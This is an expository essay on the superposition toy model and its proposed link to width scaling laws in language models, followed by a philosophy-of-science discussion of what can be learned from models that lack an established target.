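The 1/m comes from the overlap between random directions. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in m dimensions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. A typical overlap is the square root of this, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 400. Quadrupling the width therefore cuts the squared error from a single overlap to a quarter.

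This isn't yet the loss, because one active feature disturbs every other output. With 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, its squared overlaps with the others add up to about 100, far more than the error from ignoring it. The network needs its bias and ReLU to suppress most of this. Suppose E features are active on average, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2, whose average square is 4/3. The interference on any one output is a sum of about E small random terms, with variance 4E/(3m). To keep nearly all the inactive outputs at zero, the bias has to be about −B, where

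B² = 2 log(n/E) · 4E/(3m)

The bias also lowers the outputs of the active features by B. Longer directions can offset three quarters of the resulting squared error, which leaves B²/4, or

(2E/3m) · log(n/E)

This agrees with the formula that Guo and colleagues derive for large networks that store every feature. With n = 10,000 and E = 10, it gives these values:

| Width m | Typical interference | B | Squared error per active feature |
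|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.046 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.012 |

The logarithm does not contain m, so doubling the width halves the error. The formula depends on the frequencies of individual features only through their sum E, which is why the exponent changes so little from one distribution to another. Uneven frequencies did lower the loss in the networks Guo and colleagues trained, because the frequent features had a larger share of the space and so received less interference.

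Guo and colleagues also found that the rule holds only above the critical width at which the network begins to store every feature. Well below that width, most of the loss comes from ignored features, so it hardly depends on m.

### Finding counterparts in a language model

The sweep alone was not evidence about language models. Liu, Liu and Gore also had to identify a measurable counterpart in language models for each toy-model setting, and make a prediction that the measurements could contradict.

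The features were the hardest to match. Liu, Liu and Gore used tokens as the features, which are the words and word fragments that a model takes as input and produces as output. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final hidden vector by a matrix called the *language-model head* to get a score for each possible next token. The matrix has one row per token. These rows can stand in for feature directions, and the list of them is complete. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions.

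| Toy network | Language model | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features, n | Number of tokens | The model's vocabulary |
| Hidden dimensions, m | Width | The model's published design |
| Degree of superposition | Lengths and overlaps of the rows in the head | The trained weights |
| Feature frequencies | Token frequencies | Counts in text |
| Squared error | The part of the prediction loss that depends on width | Tests on text and a fitted curve |

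This table has no separate row for weight decay. Developers also train language models with weight decay, but a given rate may not have the same effect there as in the toy model. The property that weight decay controls in the toy model does carry over, and anyone can read it from the weights.

A language model's prediction loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Cross-entropy responds to small interference in a similar way to squared error. Suppose a model's scores would give the right probabilities, but interference adds a small error to each score. The first-order changes in the expected loss cancel, so the loss rises by about half the variance of the errors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the errors come from random overlaps, that variance is proportional to 1/m.

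Liu, Liu and Gore tested four families of open models released between 2019 and 2024: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The models represented all their tokens, and the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m. They take this as evidence that the models are in the strong regime. In the weak regime, the rows for most tokens would have shrunk nearly to zero.

The measured overlaps don't show that training spread the rows evenly, because the rows of an untrained, random matrix would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Some overlap is unavoidable when the vocabulary is larger than the width, and 1/m is close to the lowest possible average. By the Welch bound, n directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is 0.00128 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.00130 for 1/m. The measurement does rule out heads that drop rare tokens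 or bunch most rows together.

Liu, Liu and Gore separately tested how the loss depends on width. After allowing for a part that does not depend on width, they found that the loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They also converted the published scaling law for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained at many sizes, from parameter counts to widths and got an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, though each is about two error margins below it.

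Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i. This corresponds to a ≈ 1, so weak superposition of tokens would have given an exponent near 0. But an exponent of 1 alone doesn't establish strong superposition, because weak superposition of other features with a = 2 would also give 1. The measurements of the head are needed to rule this out for tokens, and they can't rule it out for features in earlier layers.

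Shi and colleagues object in their survey that measurements on the head do not identify what makes the loss scale in the network as a whole. The toy has a single narrow layer, while a language model has dozens of layers that transform what the previous ones stored. An experiment closer to the toy sweep would change the overlaps at fixed width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

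### Width, depth and the statistics of text

Width is also hard to separate from depth, the number of layers, because developers usually increase both together. If width and depth stay in a fixed ratio and the loss depends only on depth, as 1/ℓ for ℓ layers, the loss still falls with width with an exponent of 1. The first study's fit could therefore have succeeded even if width had no effect of its own.

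*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by fitting separate terms for width, depth and dataset size to about 200 Chinchilla results. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08, even closer to 1 than before. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3. A second toy network provides a different explanation for this exponent, which is that if many layers do similar jobs, their errors partly average out. The fit has seven free parameters, and most open model families don't vary width and depth enough to constrain them all.

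*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and design affect only the coefficients in front of the power laws. Liu and Gore set the width and depth exponents to 1 and fitted the coefficients to three model families. The formula fitted well, but this shows only that the data are compatible with exponents of 1. They acknowledge that Pythia, with six models usable for this purpose, is less conclusive about width and depth than about training time. The third family, Farseer, can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, because its designers kept width exactly proportional to depth. The three studies have overlapping authors and all use Chinchilla results, so they are not independent replications.

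*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* varied shape directly, using 152 language models at twelve parameter counts. At a fixed number of parameters, extra width means fewer layers, so a wider model isn't automatically better. Because the toy's matrix WᵀW describes only one bottleneck, the study measured overlap using gradients. For models of 10 to 50 million parameters, it found a region where both loss and this measure of overlap were low. This is an association between loss and overlap, and it provides little evidence about much larger models.

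Most other explanations of scaling laws start from power laws in the data. If the frequencies of skills or facts follow a power law and a model learns the common ones first, its loss also falls as a power law, much as it does under weak superposition. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law for word frequencies and derives a power law for how vocabulary grows with text length. This leads to a power law for how information content grows with text length, and then to one for the loss of a model with limited data, parameters or computing power.

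Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how the loss falls with the amount of training data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with a longer context. Their formula closely matched the results when they trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text. It has no free parameters, so this is a stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards. The result concerns dataset size, so it doesn't contradict the 1/m rule, but it conflicts with the idea that data never affect an exponent. Liu and Gore suggest that such theories describe early training, when the predicted probabilities are still spread out. They put the predicted exponents at 0.14 to 0.19 and say that the exponent is closer to one third later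 in training.

Training one model design at several widths on several kinds of text, with depth fixed, would test the two kinds of explanation against each other. The width exponent should differ between texts with different statistics if it reflects feature frequencies, but stay near 1 while the coefficient changes if it reflects random overlaps.

The toy model also predicts that the critical width grows as E log(n/E). Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka that found the same growth in narrow models trained to imitate a larger language model. Below the critical width, the narrow models' loss leveled off at a floor that Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

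### What the first toy study expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to generalize to real networks. They had doubts about whether the geometry and the way training unfolds would generalize too. Their main check was to compare the toy model's predictions with what researchers had observed of polysemantic neurons.

The scaling result depends only on the part they trusted. It requires more features than dimensions and directions that are spread fairly evenly, but it doesn't require pentagons or antipodal pairs. Liu and Gore found that in language models, the part of the loss due to unfinished training falls roughly as the inverse cube root of training time. When they left the exponent free, fits to four Pythia models gave 0.31 to 0.37. They attribute this rule to the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities,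 which the toy doesn't have.

Antipodal pairs also appear in language models, but they probably mean something different there. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the most frequently active atoms of sparse autoencoders tend to form such pairs. In the toy model, the two members of a pair are unrelated features. An autoencoder, however, needs two opposite atoms to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair they describe reconstructs a specific single direction, which fits the idea that its two atoms represent one quantity.

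### Are real features sparse, independent and one-dimensional?

Features in the toy data are rarely active. The same is true of individual tokens, because only one token comes next, but some features inside a language model are active often. Sun and colleagues tested whether frequently active atoms are accidents of autoencoder training. They removed the directions these atoms span from the model's activations and trained new autoencoders on the rest. Far fewer frequently active atoms emerged, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model. The original atoms related to text structure in early layers, meaning in middle layers and the coming output in the final layers.

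The 1/m rule can still hold when features are frequent. In the formula above, frequent features raise E, which increases both the loss at every width and the critical width without changing the exponent. The formula would fit less well if a few features were active almost all the time, because it treats interference as the sum of many small, unpredictable contributions.

Correlations are a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes that a feature's overlaps are unrelated to which features are active at the same time. The Wikipedia words that Prieto and colleagues studied violate this assumption, since weight decay encouraged related words to overlap. Weight decay penalizes the total squared length of the feature directions. Storing n features separately in m dimensions takes a total of about n, while a linear network that exploits correlations among them needs only m. For 10,000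 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is a tenfold reduction.

Correlations between features make weight decay harder to use as a control. With independent features, stronger decay makes the network drop the rare ones. With correlated features, it can also make the network store related ones close together, so changing the decay affects both how many features the network stores and how it arranges them. Guo and colleagues consider only correlations that leave all features interchangeable, which excludes clusters of related words. It is not known whether a language model's loss would still fall as 1/m if most of the interference came from within such clusters.

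The toy model also gives each feature a single direction, along which only its strength varies. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that counts to decide where to break a line. It represents the count as a position on a curve through several dimensions. A single dimension would not keep the counts distinct enough, and a separate dimension for each count would use more dimensions than necessary.

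Such curves also affect what models do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the model's average activity for particular values of a concept, such as Wednesday, and moved the activity gradually from one value to the next. On tasks such as naming colors and describing temperatures, the model's answers changed smoothly.

It is harder to say how common these features are. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that much of the structure in one layer of the language model Qwen 3.5 was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. But most of the learned units used very few dimensions only when the method required sparsity, and most used all the dimensions available to them when it didn't. The sparsity requirement makes the units easier to interpret, but it may also make the language model look more like the toy.

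The 1/m rule could still hold for features with several dimensions. The squared projection of a random direction onto a k-dimensional subspace averages k/m, by the same symmetry argument as before, and this still halves when the width doubles. The number of features, n, is harder to define, because seven weekdays on a circle can count as seven overlapping features or as one two-dimensional feature. Liu, Liu and Gore avoided this choice by using tokens, which come from a fixed list, but anyone who extends their test to the hidden layers will have to make it before calculating n/m.

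## What philosophers say can be learned from a model without a target

Liu, Liu and Gore could test a toy result on language models because they had first decided what each part of the toy model corresponded to in a language model. Most of the sweeps had no such mapping, but the people who ran them still learned something. Philosophers of science disagree about how people can learn from a model when there is no real system to check it against.

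### Learning from a representation

An engineer who puts a scale model of an airplane in a wind tunnel measures how air flows around the model. To apply the results to the airplane, she relies on the model having the same shape as the airplane wherever shape affects the flow. *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) uses this example to describe the standard view that models teach us about the world by representing parts of it. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what makes a representation good. Some require an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between the structures of the model and its target, while others require only similarity in the respects that matter.

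Both standards involve comparing the model with something else, which nobody could do for the toy network in 2022 because nobody knew the features of any real network.

Weisberg holds a similarity view, but in *Simulation and Similarity* (2013) he does not require a model's target to exist. Biologists have modeled species with three sexes to understand why there are usually two, so their model has a hypothetical target. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, has no target. People study it for its own sake and learn about the grid. If the toy network is like the Game of Life, the flat stretch at half a dimension per feature is a fact only about the toy network.

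Roman Frigg and James Nguyen use Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin's theory of pictures to explain how a model can have content without a target. A painting can be a unicorn-picture even though there are no unicorns for it to depict. The kind of picture it is depends on how people interpret the marks on the canvas, not on whether it depicts a particular individual. For example, a caricature of Winston Churchill as a bulldog is a bulldog-picture, though it depicts Churchill.

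Knuuttila (2020), in *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, summarizes what Frigg and Nguyen add for models that do have targets. Such a model denotes its target and exemplifies certain properties, as a tailor's swatch exemplifies a color. A *key* translates these into properties the target might have, which the user then attributes to it. In one of their examples, a machine built to model the economy pumps water through pipes and tanks, and the key translates flows of water into flows of commodities.

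On this account, the toy network is a picture of a network with too many features for its dimensions. Anyone who knows the conventions can read a column of W as a feature's direction and Iᵢ as its usefulness without asking which real network has those features. When Liu, Liu and Gore turned to GPT-2 and the other language models, they supplied a target and a key that matched features to tokens and hidden dimensions to width.

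Knuuttila asks where scientists get the key that translates properties of a model into properties of a target. By the time they have it, most of the scientific work is over, and she suspects that they did much of it by modeling. The scaling study supports her, because choosing tokens as the features, finding a measure of superposition in the weights and connecting squared error to prediction loss took more effort than reading off the result. A defender of Frigg and Nguyen could fairly reply that an account of what representation consists of doesn't have to explain how scientists achieve it, but this leaves open what people learn from a sweep before they have a key.

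She also objects that Frigg and Nguyen treat mathematical models as imagined objects, which exist only in scientists' minds and so can't easily be compared. The trained toy networks avoid this problem because anyone can inspect their weights. It is more of a problem for the larger network that Elhage and colleagues imagined behind the input, with one neuron for every feature. Two researchers may imagine it with quite different features, and they have no object to inspect to find out whether they do.

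### Learning from an artifact

In *Modelling and representing* (2011), Tarja Knuuttila asks how people build a model and what they can do with it. She thinks the relation between a model and its target is the wrong place to start. She regards models, including equations on paper, as made objects that people learn from by manipulating them. In *Epistemic artifacts and the modal dimension of modeling* (2021), she describes a model as an artificial system of dependencies, limited in ways that help answer a particular scientific question.

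Knuuttila sees those limits as part of the method, though someone who judges models by their accuracy will see them as defects. For example, cutting the toy network down to two features and one hidden dimension made it less realistic but easier to learn from.

She also argues that a model's form affects what people can learn from it. Henighan and colleagues saw this when the same weights looked disordered in a plot of features but formed a polygon in a plot of training examples.

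Her economic example is a 1970 paper by James Tobin. Milton Friedman had argued that changes in the money supply cause changes in income, partly because turning points in the money supply come before turning points in income. Tobin built an imaginary economy in which investment and government spending determine income, and the money supply only adjusts to it. In this economy, too, the money supply turned before income did, so the timing could not show that money was the cause. Tobin said explicitly that he did not believe the model described a real economy.

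The objection that depth might explain the scaling results as well as width does works the same way. A reader can doubt that a language model's loss depends only on its number of layers and still see that the original fit can't rule this out. Like Tobin's economy, the imaginary case shows researchers what further evidence they need.

Knuuttila's biological example is the *repressilator*, a loop of three genes in which each suppresses the next. Biologists had long suspected that feedback between genes could produce rhythms in a cell, but nobody had directly shown such a design working in a living cell. Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler first simulated the circuit on a computer to find which conditions favored steady rhythms. Then they assembled it from well-understood parts and put it into bacteria. The three genes do not occur in this combination in nature, so the circuit was not a copy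 of anything. The bacteria produced rhythmic pulses of a fluorescent protein, but the timing and strength of the pulses varied from cell to cell.

Other researchers built an electronic version, which kept a steady rhythm despite electrical noise. They also got a group of these circuits to synchronize. But they couldn't explain why the bacteria failed to synchronize, because they lacked what Frigg and Nguyen call a key, a way to tell which electronic quantities corresponded to which biochemical ones.

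The toy network resembles the repressilator in that Elhage and colleagues assembled familiar components into a new system to see whether a suspected process could occur. The network also has a mathematical counterpart, the formula for its loss, which is easier to analyze but can't show what training will do.

If a model needs no target, something else must separate an informative model from an idle one. Uskali Mäki distinguishes models that people study to learn about the world from models that have become "freely floating" subjects of inquiry. Knuuttila replies that models rarely fall neatly into these two groups. The question that motivates a model and the knowledge used to build it already connect it to what people know about the world. Comparing its results with those of other models, experiments and observations provides further support.

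The motivating question alone gives little reason to believe a toy model's results, since almost anything people build answers some question. The knowledge built into the model is a better guide, and it varies across the model's parts. The ReLU and the training method come straight from the practice of building networks. The belief that features are sparse has some support, which Elhage and colleagues trace to older research on vision and the statistics of natural images. The assumption that feature values are spread uniformly has no support. So a result that depends only on sparsity and the ReLU starts with more credibility than one that depends on how the values are spread, such as the exact density below which two equally important features share a dimension.

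Comparing a single model's findings with other results also separates those that recur elsewhere from those that don't. The switch from memorized examples to general features appeared in the networks of Henighan and colleagues, of Jermyn, and of Hobbhahn, while the enormous test loss appeared only in Jermyn's. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a result is idle than whether a whole model is.

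Some of these comparisons are with real networks, so a defender of the standard view can object that the model has a target after all. Knuuttila accepts that models can represent targets, but she argues that any such relation has to be established with its own evidence, and so can't be what justifies a model's results in the first place. Her account fits the history of the toy network better than the standard view does, since three years passed between the first sweeps and the measurements on language-model heads. It is less helpful to someone in 2022 who wanted to know whether those measurements would succeed.

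### Learning what is possible

Grüne-Yanoff defines learning from a model as a change in confidence in a hypothesis, where the model justifies the change. The hypothesis has to be about the world, since nobody doubts that studying a model teaches people about that model. But it can be about what *could* happen in the world, and he thinks a model can justify a change in confidence in such a hypothesis even if nobody has shown that the model represents anything.

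Grüne-Yanoff's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling scattered two kinds of tokens on a checkerboard and moved any token if more than half of its neighbors were of the other kind. The tokens ended up in separate clusters, although the rule represents only a preference not to be in the minority. The board did not represent any city. According to Grüne-Yanoff, many people had thought that racist preferences were necessary for segregation, and the model gave them a reason to be less sure.

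The experiments of Lecomte and colleagues have the same structure. Mixed neurons, which respond to several features, formed in networks that had more dimensions than they needed. This gave anyone who thought such neurons form only when a network is short of dimensions a reason to change their mind. The case is stronger than Schelling's in one respect, because the mixed neurons formed in actual networks during training, while Schelling's moving rule was only a possible process.

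A model can also show that a hypothesis is compatible with evidence that seemed to refute it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people value a reward in inverse proportion to how long they have to wait for it. Critics thought this would make people far more impulsive than they are. In Ainslie's model, people also predict their own future choices and take the predictions into account, which makes them only moderately impulsive. Nobody can test that process directly, but if it is possible, the observed behavior does not rule out his hypothesis. Similarly, finding neurons that respond to a single thing in a real layer does not show that the layer is free of superposition, because in the network that computed absolute values, such neurons formed alongside neurons that respond to several things.

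These arguments depend on what "possible" means. Something is *epistemically* possible if current knowledge does not rule it out. It is *objectively* possible if the world really could be that way, whatever anyone knows. Before 2022, superposition in language models was epistemically possible because nobody had shown otherwise, and no toy model was needed to establish that. The claim that it is objectively possible is more interesting and needs justification.

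The philosopher Michela Massimi, who has written about exploratory models in physics, suggests that the laws of nature can provide one. Knuuttila summarizes the question as whether physicists can conceive of the modeled situation within the bounds of those laws, or guided by them. She adds that most sciences have no comparable laws. For neural networks, theorems can partly take their place. The dimensionalities of the features can't add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions, whatever the weights are. A layer with 30 dimensions therefore can't give half a dimension to each of 80 features, in a toy model or a language model. But such theorems don't determine which of the possible weights training can reach.

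In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling (2022) offers a more general justification. She starts from how people know everyday possibilities. If other horses of the same breed and size as Joey have jumped a fence of 1.3 meters, we can conclude that Joey could jump it too, even if he never has. She calls the other horses his *epistemic counterparts*. Which similarities count depends on the question. The fact that a mare has given birth is no evidence that Joey, a stallion, could do so. Scientists often ask about possibilities for which no counterpart exists, and in her view they build models to serve as counterparts.

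The toy model can be a counterpart of a language model for one question and not for another. If the question is whether training can produce more features than dimensions, the relevant similarities include sparse features and a nonlinear function that filters interference, which language models may have. If the question is whether features could form regular pentagons, it also matters that the toy model's features are almost identical and independent, which is almost certainly not true of a language model's features.

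Roberto Fumagalli argues that people can't learn anything about the world from a model that has no link to it. He is responding to Grüne-Yanoff, who defended *minimal models* in 2009. By Grüne-Yanoff's definition, such a model doesn't resemble the world, isn't constrained by natural laws, and doesn't isolate any real factor. In *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), Fumagalli argues that defenders of minimal models never explain which of the models' properties people are supposed to learn from. He concludes that a minimal model can prompt learning about a real system only if someone adds information or assumptions about that system. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, he extends the argument to claims about objective possibility, and criticizes Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff for holding that minimal models can justify such claims.

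The two sides are closer than this suggests. Grüne-Yanoff also says that people learn from a model only in combination with what they already know. In Schelling's case, this included examples of people in restaurants, clubs and classrooms who prefer not to be in the minority. Grüne-Yanoff thinks it is enough that the model's rule for moving and people's actual decisions fall under the same concept, even if they do not resemble each other. Fumagalli would count the examples as additional information about the target, and I think he is right that the argument would be much weaker without them.

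Fumagalli also accepts that highly idealized models can provide knowledge of what is possible. The toy network is one of these models. It uses a function and a training method that real networks use, and Elhage and colleagues chose its sparse data to isolate a factor they thought was real. His argument against minimal models therefore does not rule out learning from the toy network, but if he is right, anyone who uses it to draw a conclusion about another network must say what connects them.

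### A claim of impossibility

The modal account is easiest to test on the claim that a network can't store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that experience with linear models would suggest this limit, and that if networks couldn't exceed it, "the superposition hypothesis may be comfortably dismissed". But the claim can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

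| Version of the claim | Evidence against it | Link to other networks needed? |
|---|---|---|
| No weights can do it | The weights [1, −1], which restore every input with one active feature | No |
| Training never finds such weights | The trained toy networks | No |
| Language models can't do it | The toys, if they are similar in the relevant respects, or measurements on language models | Yes, for the toys |

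A short calculation refutes the version about weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that mathematicians had even better reasons to reject it. Work on *compressed sensing* had shown that one can often recover a list of numbers from a shorter one if most of the original numbers are zero. Anyone who knew this work already had little confidence in that version, and so learned little from the calculation on Grüne-Yanoff's definition. Storing dense features this way without error remains impossible.

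The version about training can be refuted only with trained networks, because weights that do the job could exist without gradient descent ever finding them, as Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner suspect of their own construction. A single trained network that stores extra features is enough to refute it. The toy is one of the things the claim is about, so the refutation needs no inference from model to target for Fumagalli to question.

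The toy networks are not language models, so they only made it more plausible that a language model could store more features than it has dimensions, to the extent that the two are similar in relevant ways. The later measurements on language-model heads showed that those models do store more tokens than they have dimensions, so the argument from toy networks is no longer needed for that kind of feature.

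### Learning from a specimen

If the toy is itself a neural network, a sweep is an experiment on real, though very small, networks. Elhage and colleagues briefly argue that because their toys are simple ReLU networks, it is fair to say that neural networks show these properties "in at least some regimes".

The historian of economics Mary Morgan has compared laboratory experiments with mathematical models. Economists experiment on people, who also make up real economies, while a model is made of something else. Morgan thinks this shared material gives experiments an advantage when researchers extend the results to the world. In her view, a model can surprise its builder by revealing unexpected consequences of its assumptions, but an experiment can also *confound* the experimenter by producing something that the accepted theory can't explain.

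The toy networks don't fit neatly on either side. McGrath's solution with two features in the same direction surprised Elhage and colleagues, but it followed from equations they had written, so it was the kind of surprise that models produce. But the toy networks are made of the same material as the systems they are meant to explain. People also wrote down all the operations of a large language model, and its behavior can baffle them only because they can't work out the consequences of billions of weights. The contrast between built models and found objects is therefore less useful here than in economics, where nobody designed the economy from scratch.

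The philosopher Wendy Parker disputes the importance of shared material. In her view, similarity in the respects relevant to the question justifies an inference, and shared material helps only when it provides that similarity. For example, meteorologists can predict tomorrow's weather better with a computer simulation than with a tank of real air and water. She also argues that running a simulation is itself an experiment, in which the computer is the system being studied.

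Her point applies directly to the toys, because knowing only that two models are neural networks gives no reason to expect a result from one to carry over to the other. The network in the first sweep has 100 weights and 20 biases, while the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, roughly a million times as many. GPT-2 also has many layers rather than one narrow layer, and it learns from a different kind of data.

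Sweeps can partly show which similarities are relevant. Superposition disappeared when Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU, and it came back without the neat pairs when Scherlis and colleagues used squaring instead. So a network that shares only some suitable nonlinearity with the toy is similar enough to support a claim about superposition, but not a claim about pairs. Most scientists who study one species to learn about another can't change their specimens this freely. But sweeps can test only the properties that someone thinks to vary, and all the toys may share an important property that nobody has varied.

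Running more networks of the same design does not solve this problem. A thousand runs show what that design does, but they count as only one example for claims about networks in general. One example can show that something happens, but not that it usually does. If researchers drew five designs at random from all those in use and found superposition in every one, as many as 45 percent of designs could still lack it, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The toy designs weren't even a random sample, since researchers chose them because they were small and easy to analyze.

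Elliott-Graves, in *What are General Models About?*, describes a similar difficulty in ecology. A model that covers many systems has to leave out the details peculiar to each, and if those details affect the outcome, it will fit most of the systems badly. The simplest model of population growth has no limits on growth, so in a sense it applies to every species, but it fits well only for bacteria in a laboratory, and only for a while. The budget argument of Scherlis and colleagues is similarly broad, because it applies whenever features compete for dimensions. It can't be used to work out how much giving a particular feature more of a dimension improves a language model, and the amount may differ from model to model.

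### Whether the toys had a target

Elhage and colleagues did not model any particular network, but they may still have modeled something. They describe their data as "intended to simulate" the properties they believed real features have, so they were trying to get those properties right. The two main readings are that the toy model has no target, like the Game of Life, and that it has an unusual kind of target.

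Elliott-Graves's distinction between general and generic models is useful for the second reading. A *general* model applies to many particular systems, as the standard model of limited population growth applies to human populations and laboratory flies. A *generic* model describes the basic workings of a phenomenon rather than any particular case. Her example is Schelling's checkerboard, which is a model of segregation, not of Chicago or any list of cities. She disagrees with Weisberg, who thinks that both kinds of model have a generalized target that leaves out the details of particular systems. In her view, general models have many particular targets, while generic models have a single generic target.

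On this reading, the toy's target is superposition in trained networks in general. Part of the target is also hypothetical. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature, and wrote their paper with a feature in mind as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. Under it, the input x stands for the activity of a network that nobody has built. If large networks never devote one neuron to each feature, such a network may be impossible, and the toy would then be compressing something that could not exist.

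Calling the target hypothetical does not by itself justify any conclusion about real networks. One of the objections Fumagalli rejects appeals to hypothetical targets. The choice between the two readings still affects how researchers should respond to later findings.

| Later finding or proposal | If the toy has no target | If its target is generic |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated words can help reconstruct each other | A result about a different artifact | Evidence that the toy leaves out something important |
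| Measuring the sparsity of features in real networks | No reason to change the toy | A way to correct the toy |
| No sign of square antiprisms in language models | Irrelevant to the toy | A reason to treat the geometry as a peculiarity of the toy |

Researchers have mostly behaved as if the toy's target were generic. The Alignment Forum post criticized the toy's loss for penalizing small interference in a way that large networks probably don't, a criticism that would make little sense for a model without a target, such as the Game of Life. Prieto and colleagues replaced the independent features with real word counts because they thought the original data were unrealistic. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating the sparsity and importance of real features as an open problem, and such estimates would have no bearing on a toy without a target.

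Some parts of the toy fit the other reading better. Elhage and colleagues called the uniform distribution of feature values arbitrary, so it isn't meant to simulate anything. They started out wanting to understand neurons in larger models, but came to find the toys "surprisingly interesting in their own right". When Chen and colleagues looked for polygons with up to 203 corners, they were doing mathematics about the toy, and their results would hold whatever anyone discovered about language models.

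Elliott-Graves applies her distinction to the *use* of a model rather than the model itself, which is consistent with both observations. The same network can be studied for its own sake in a proof about polygons, used as a generic model in the first sweeps, and used as a general model in the scaling study, where Liu, Liu and Gore applied it to four named families. Each use has its own standard of success, so a proof has to be valid, a generic model has to describe how superposition could arise, and a general model has to fit the systems it is applied to.

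She warns that confusing these uses leads to two kinds of mistake. One is to apply a model to too many systems, such as by expecting every layer of every network to follow the 1/m rule because tokens in four families do. The other is to treat an explanation of how something could happen as an explanation of how it does happen. Superposition could explain why a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, but so could an accident of training, and the toy model can't show which explanation is true of that neuron.

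Grüne-Yanoff avoids much of the dispute by writing about models that lack an *established* representation relation to a real target, rather than models that lack a target. The toy network was a model of this kind in 2022. Its makers hoped that it represented something about real networks and had reasons for some of its assumptions, but had measured none of them. Later work on language-model heads established a relation for tokens and for width, but nobody has yet established one for features in the hidden layers.
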